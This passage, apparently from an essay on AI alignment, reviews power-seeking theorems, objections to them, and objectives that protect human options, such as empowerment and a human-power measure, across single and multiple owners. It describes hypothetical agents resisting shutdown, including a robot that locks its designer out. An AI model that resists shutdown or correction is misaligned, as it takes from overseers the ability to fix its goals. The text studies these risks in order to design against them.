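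The same argument supports cases both for and against keeping options open. It suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase immediately, since breaking it would leave fewer options. It also implies that policies maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown when shutdown is a state they cannot leave.

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite, fully observed MDPs. The version for average reward applies more widely than the version for all discount factors, which requires symmetries that few environments have exactly. An action that leads to more POWER also isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one small environment, such an action is optimal for only a third of random rewards.

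### The dispute over trained systems

Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies, but they say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* later extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

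In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises three objections. The first is that resistance to shutdown falls far short of the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and the theorem does little to explain how an agent would get from one to the other. Preserving options may even give an agent a reason to leave people in place, since they are part of what it can interact with. This objection matters for arguments about catastrophe, but less for a designer who wants to correct a reward, for whom resistance to shutdown is already the problem.

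Thorstad next objects to predicting behaviour by counting states. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with ten harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep, then 10 of the 13 end states in the room example would be harmless. Most shuffled rewards would favour going to one of them, so designers could solve the problem just by adding such states. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all ten about equally, then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

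The last objection is that training doesn't permute rewards at random. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her is not lucky to have avoided the reverse preference, even though that preference is a permutation of their own. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this and note that some permutations are more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards. In their later work on side effects, they add that a reward function may be better understood as reinforcing whatever computation led to reward during training than as a goal the trained system pursues.

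I would not, then, treat the share of permutations as a probability that a trained system will resist correction.

The theorem matters here even without that probability, because it shows that a designer can't count on a mistaken reward to make an agent accept shutdown. One ordinary proxy was enough for the robot making product A to gain from locking the designer out.

### Effects that run through other systems

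AUP measures what the agent itself can attain. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical and review the objection that the agent's own abilities can stay the same while other systems or people, acting under its influence, change the world a great deal. The penalty for losing abilities still works, because the agent loses an option no matter who removes it. But the penalty for gaining abilities, which was supposed to keep correction possible, can miss power that ends up outside the agent.

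Measures of the world itself, such as a long list of prices, temperatures and other features, don't have this gap. But someone has to choose features that capture what people care about, which brings back much of the problem of specifying a reward.

### Protecting the person's options instead

Some researchers propose that the agent should protect the options of the people around it. The oldest measure of a person's options is empowerment, the maximum amount of information that the person's actions can carry about the states that follow. If the outcome of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach, so a person who can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment.

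In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) use empowerment to build assistants that don't need to infer a person's goal. They report success in a user study where a person and the assistant shared control in the game Lunar Lander. They also hope the method will avoid assistants that are helpful but constricting.

Empowerment doesn't depend on reward, so on its own it doesn't bound regret. A person who can reach 1,000 worthless states has about 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a person who can reach only two states, one of which is exactly what they want. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment can be equal at two positions even if only one lets the agent choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently.

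Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person can attain. For each possible goal g, C(g) is the discounted probability that the person attains it, given a model of how people behave and what the robot does. The person's power in bits is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over possible goals

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of axioms and suggest setting ζ to 2. Because C(g) depends on how people actually behave, an option a person would never find adds little. Turner and colleagues show why this is needed with the example of a lottery, where some choice of ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say the buyer has the power to win.

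Disabling the off-switch affects this measure very differently from how it affects the agent's own attainable values. Suppose the designer can get the robot to pursue any of three objectives, A, B or C. Without discounting, the measure for the designer is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the robot locks the designer out and pursues only A, the measure falls to 0 bits, even though the robot can still do everything it could before.

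With ζ = 1, if all goals are equally likely and each is worth 1 to the person, maximising the sum of C(g) minimises Bayesian regret because it maximises the person's expected reward. But the axioms require ζ to be above 1, which favours reliable options over unreliable ones. Suppose the robot can either make two of four goals certain and the other two impossible, or give all four a 60% chance. With ζ = 2, the sum of C(g)² is 2 for the first arrangement and 1.44 for the second, so the robot chooses the first. Its Bayesian regret is then 0.3 and its worst-case regret is 0.6, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for the second.

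Heitzig and Potham argue that their objective gives an agent reasons to accept correction, follow orders and avoid irreversible changes. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they conclude that it "might constitute a beneficial objective" that is safer than maximising a utility directly. The agent still needs an accurate model of human behaviour. If the model wrongly predicts that the designer would never use the off-switch, removing the switch does not reduce measured human power.

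### Several people with different true rewards

Suppose two owners share the robot for ten rounds. The first earns 1 for each round the robot spends making product A, and the second earns 1 for each round it spends making B. The robot has two regrets, one for each owner. If it always makes A, the regrets are 0 and 10, and if it alternates, they are 5 and 5. They add up to 10 however the robot divides its time between the products. A correction can't remove this regret, because neither owner has made a mistake.

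One solution is to treat a weighted sum of the two rewards as the true reward. Regret is then a single number again, but small differences in the weights can matter a great deal. With 51% of the weight on the first owner, the best policy is to make A every round, and the second owner gets nothing. Minimising the larger of the two regrets leads the robot to alternate, but this requires a common unit for the owners' rewards.

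Keeping options open is valuable here too, since agreements change. If the robot permanently converts the machine to A and the first owner leaves after round three, the second owner loses all seven remaining rounds. A robot that kept the machine flexible could switch to B at once.

Having several owners also weakens the argument for deferring to the person at the switch. Suppose the robot maximises the owners' total reward, and only the first owner has a switch. That owner will allow a plan worth 1 to them and −5 to the other owner, although the total is −4. Judged by the total, the first owner is like the error-prone person in the off-switch game, even if they choose perfectly in their own interest. If both owners have a switch, the second can stop this plan, but an owner who would lose 1 can also stop a plan worth 5 to the other, although its total is 4.

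Naiff and Goel suggest combining judgements of impact cautiously, by treating an action as high-impact if it is high-impact for anyone. They expect people to agree more about whether an action has a large impact than about whether it is good. The rule protects each person from large changes, but with enough people it may permit very few actions.

Helping one person can also reduce what another is able to do, which is the subject of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). Heitzig and Potham address this by adding up power in a way that favours people who have little of it:

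P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, their combined power falls to 0.68. If one person drops from 2 bits to 1, no gain for the other can bring it back to 1.

Since C(g) always lies between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the total by reporting enormous rewards. But C(g) also doesn't reflect how much each goal matters. Two people may each have 1 bit of power and still have very different regrets, because only one of them can attain the goal they care about most.
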